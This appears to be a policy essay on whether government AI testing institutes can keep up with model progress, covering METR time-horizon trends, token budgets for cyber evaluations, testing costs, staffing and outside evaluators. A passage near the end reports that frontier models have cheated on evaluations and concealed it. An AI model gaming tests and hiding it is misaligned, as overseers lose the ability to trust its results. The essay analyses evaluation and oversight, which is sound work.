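A body can grow every year and still fall behind the models it tests. METR, the private evaluator, measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

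If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year and about 1,000-fold in three. The UK institute's technical staff grew about 1.8-fold a year. If staff had to grow as fast as task length, a team of 100 would have to reach about 1,000 people after one year and 10,000 after two.

The number of testers a government needs depends less on the length of the tasks models can complete than on how many models companies release, how many risks the government wants to cover and how often old tests stop being useful. A tester does not sit beside the model for the whole task, and a model that can complete tasks ten times as long does not pose ten times as many kinds of danger.

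Longer horizons make it more expensive to measure how hard a task is, because evaluators often pay skilled people to attempt it. Suppose a team has 50 tasks of 27 hours each, about the longest horizon METR now reports for public models, and asks three people to try each one. That takes 4,050 hours, or between two and three years of one person's working time. With tasks ten times as long, it would take about 24 years.

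Evaluators can save most of that time by estimating how long a task would take, but the estimates are less reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the usual spread between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, although the reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks.

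The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Others doubt that the measure describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to assume that AI can already replace a researcher for weeks. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

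METR's estimate suggests that a government should expect to rebuild its hardest tests every year, with people who can design longer ones, and that a plan to hire those people over five years would be too slow. The estimate doesn't give a target for how many people to hire.

### The July 2026 briefing on test budgets

Longer tasks also need more computing power. In early July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that tests using little computing power can make a model look less capable than it is. The institute's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when its researchers let models use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token limit can stop a model before it finishes a task, as a time limit can stop a student in an exam.

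About 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only when the token limit was at least 10 million, and some needed as many as 50 million. No model completed the institute's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per hacking task | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Time horizon of one recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
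| Time horizon at the current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

These horizons are for an 80% chance of success, so they are not comparable with METR's 50% figures. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million for models from the past year.

The institute's earlier estimates used the smaller limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February the institute had found hacking horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so a government that tested only with the smaller limit could learn about a 14-hour capability more than a year late, even if its testers were excellent.

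More than one experiment supports the institute's finding that good tests need more compute, though the institute has an interest in that result. In the institute's March 2026 research, the security company Irregular used a similar approach and also found that newer models gained more from extra compute. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another paper from the institute, compared seven models released over 18 months and found no point at which extra compute stopped helping.

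More compute does not help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model reached its best score within the usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code to see whether an attack succeeds. On roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", a line MLex also highlighted in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The cost is manageable at present. According to an online summary of the March research, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, runs cost about $10 on average and $60 at most, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At $60 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $60,000.

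Longer tasks could change that quickly. The UK institute found that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week-long task billions. At the same price per token, 1,000 runs of a billion tokens each would cost $1.2 million for one model. Testing 16 models a year, as the institute did in its first year, would cost about $19 million, which is just over a fifth of its budget but more than the US center's funding for 2026. Falling prices would reduce the bill, and so would the institute's plan to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

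### Can a small staff do more with AI tools and outside evaluators?

A small team can argue that AI will do much of the extra work. The UK institute already automates part of its red-teaming. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models in July 2026 to search their own research platform for security mistakes. Such tools let each tester run more tests and read more results.

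AI tools are much less helpful for deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the current rate of progress, this may soon change. For now, AI tools save the most time on work that is easy to check, and an institute still needs experienced people to decide what to test, which is the work it finds hardest to hire for.

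Relying on the models under test is also risky. Frontier models have cheated on evaluations and concealed it, so a government that used a model to write or grade that model's own evaluation would need another way to check the results.

Outside evaluators can hire much faster than a government can. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute could help private testing firms become trusted suppliers, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet its requirements. They estimate that Britain's AI assurance industry has 12,500 jobs. Most of those workers probably could not test a frontier model for weapons risks, but they could take on more routine work, freeing the institute's specialists for the hardest tests.

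Some private evaluators also get information that governments do not. Anthropic gave METR extensive access in the autumn of 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The UK institute's testers reportedly receive no information about how companies train their best models. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

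A government without legal powers has to take such conclusions largely on trust. The EU could try to demand the missing evidence under the AI Act, but would then need people who could interpret it. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it.
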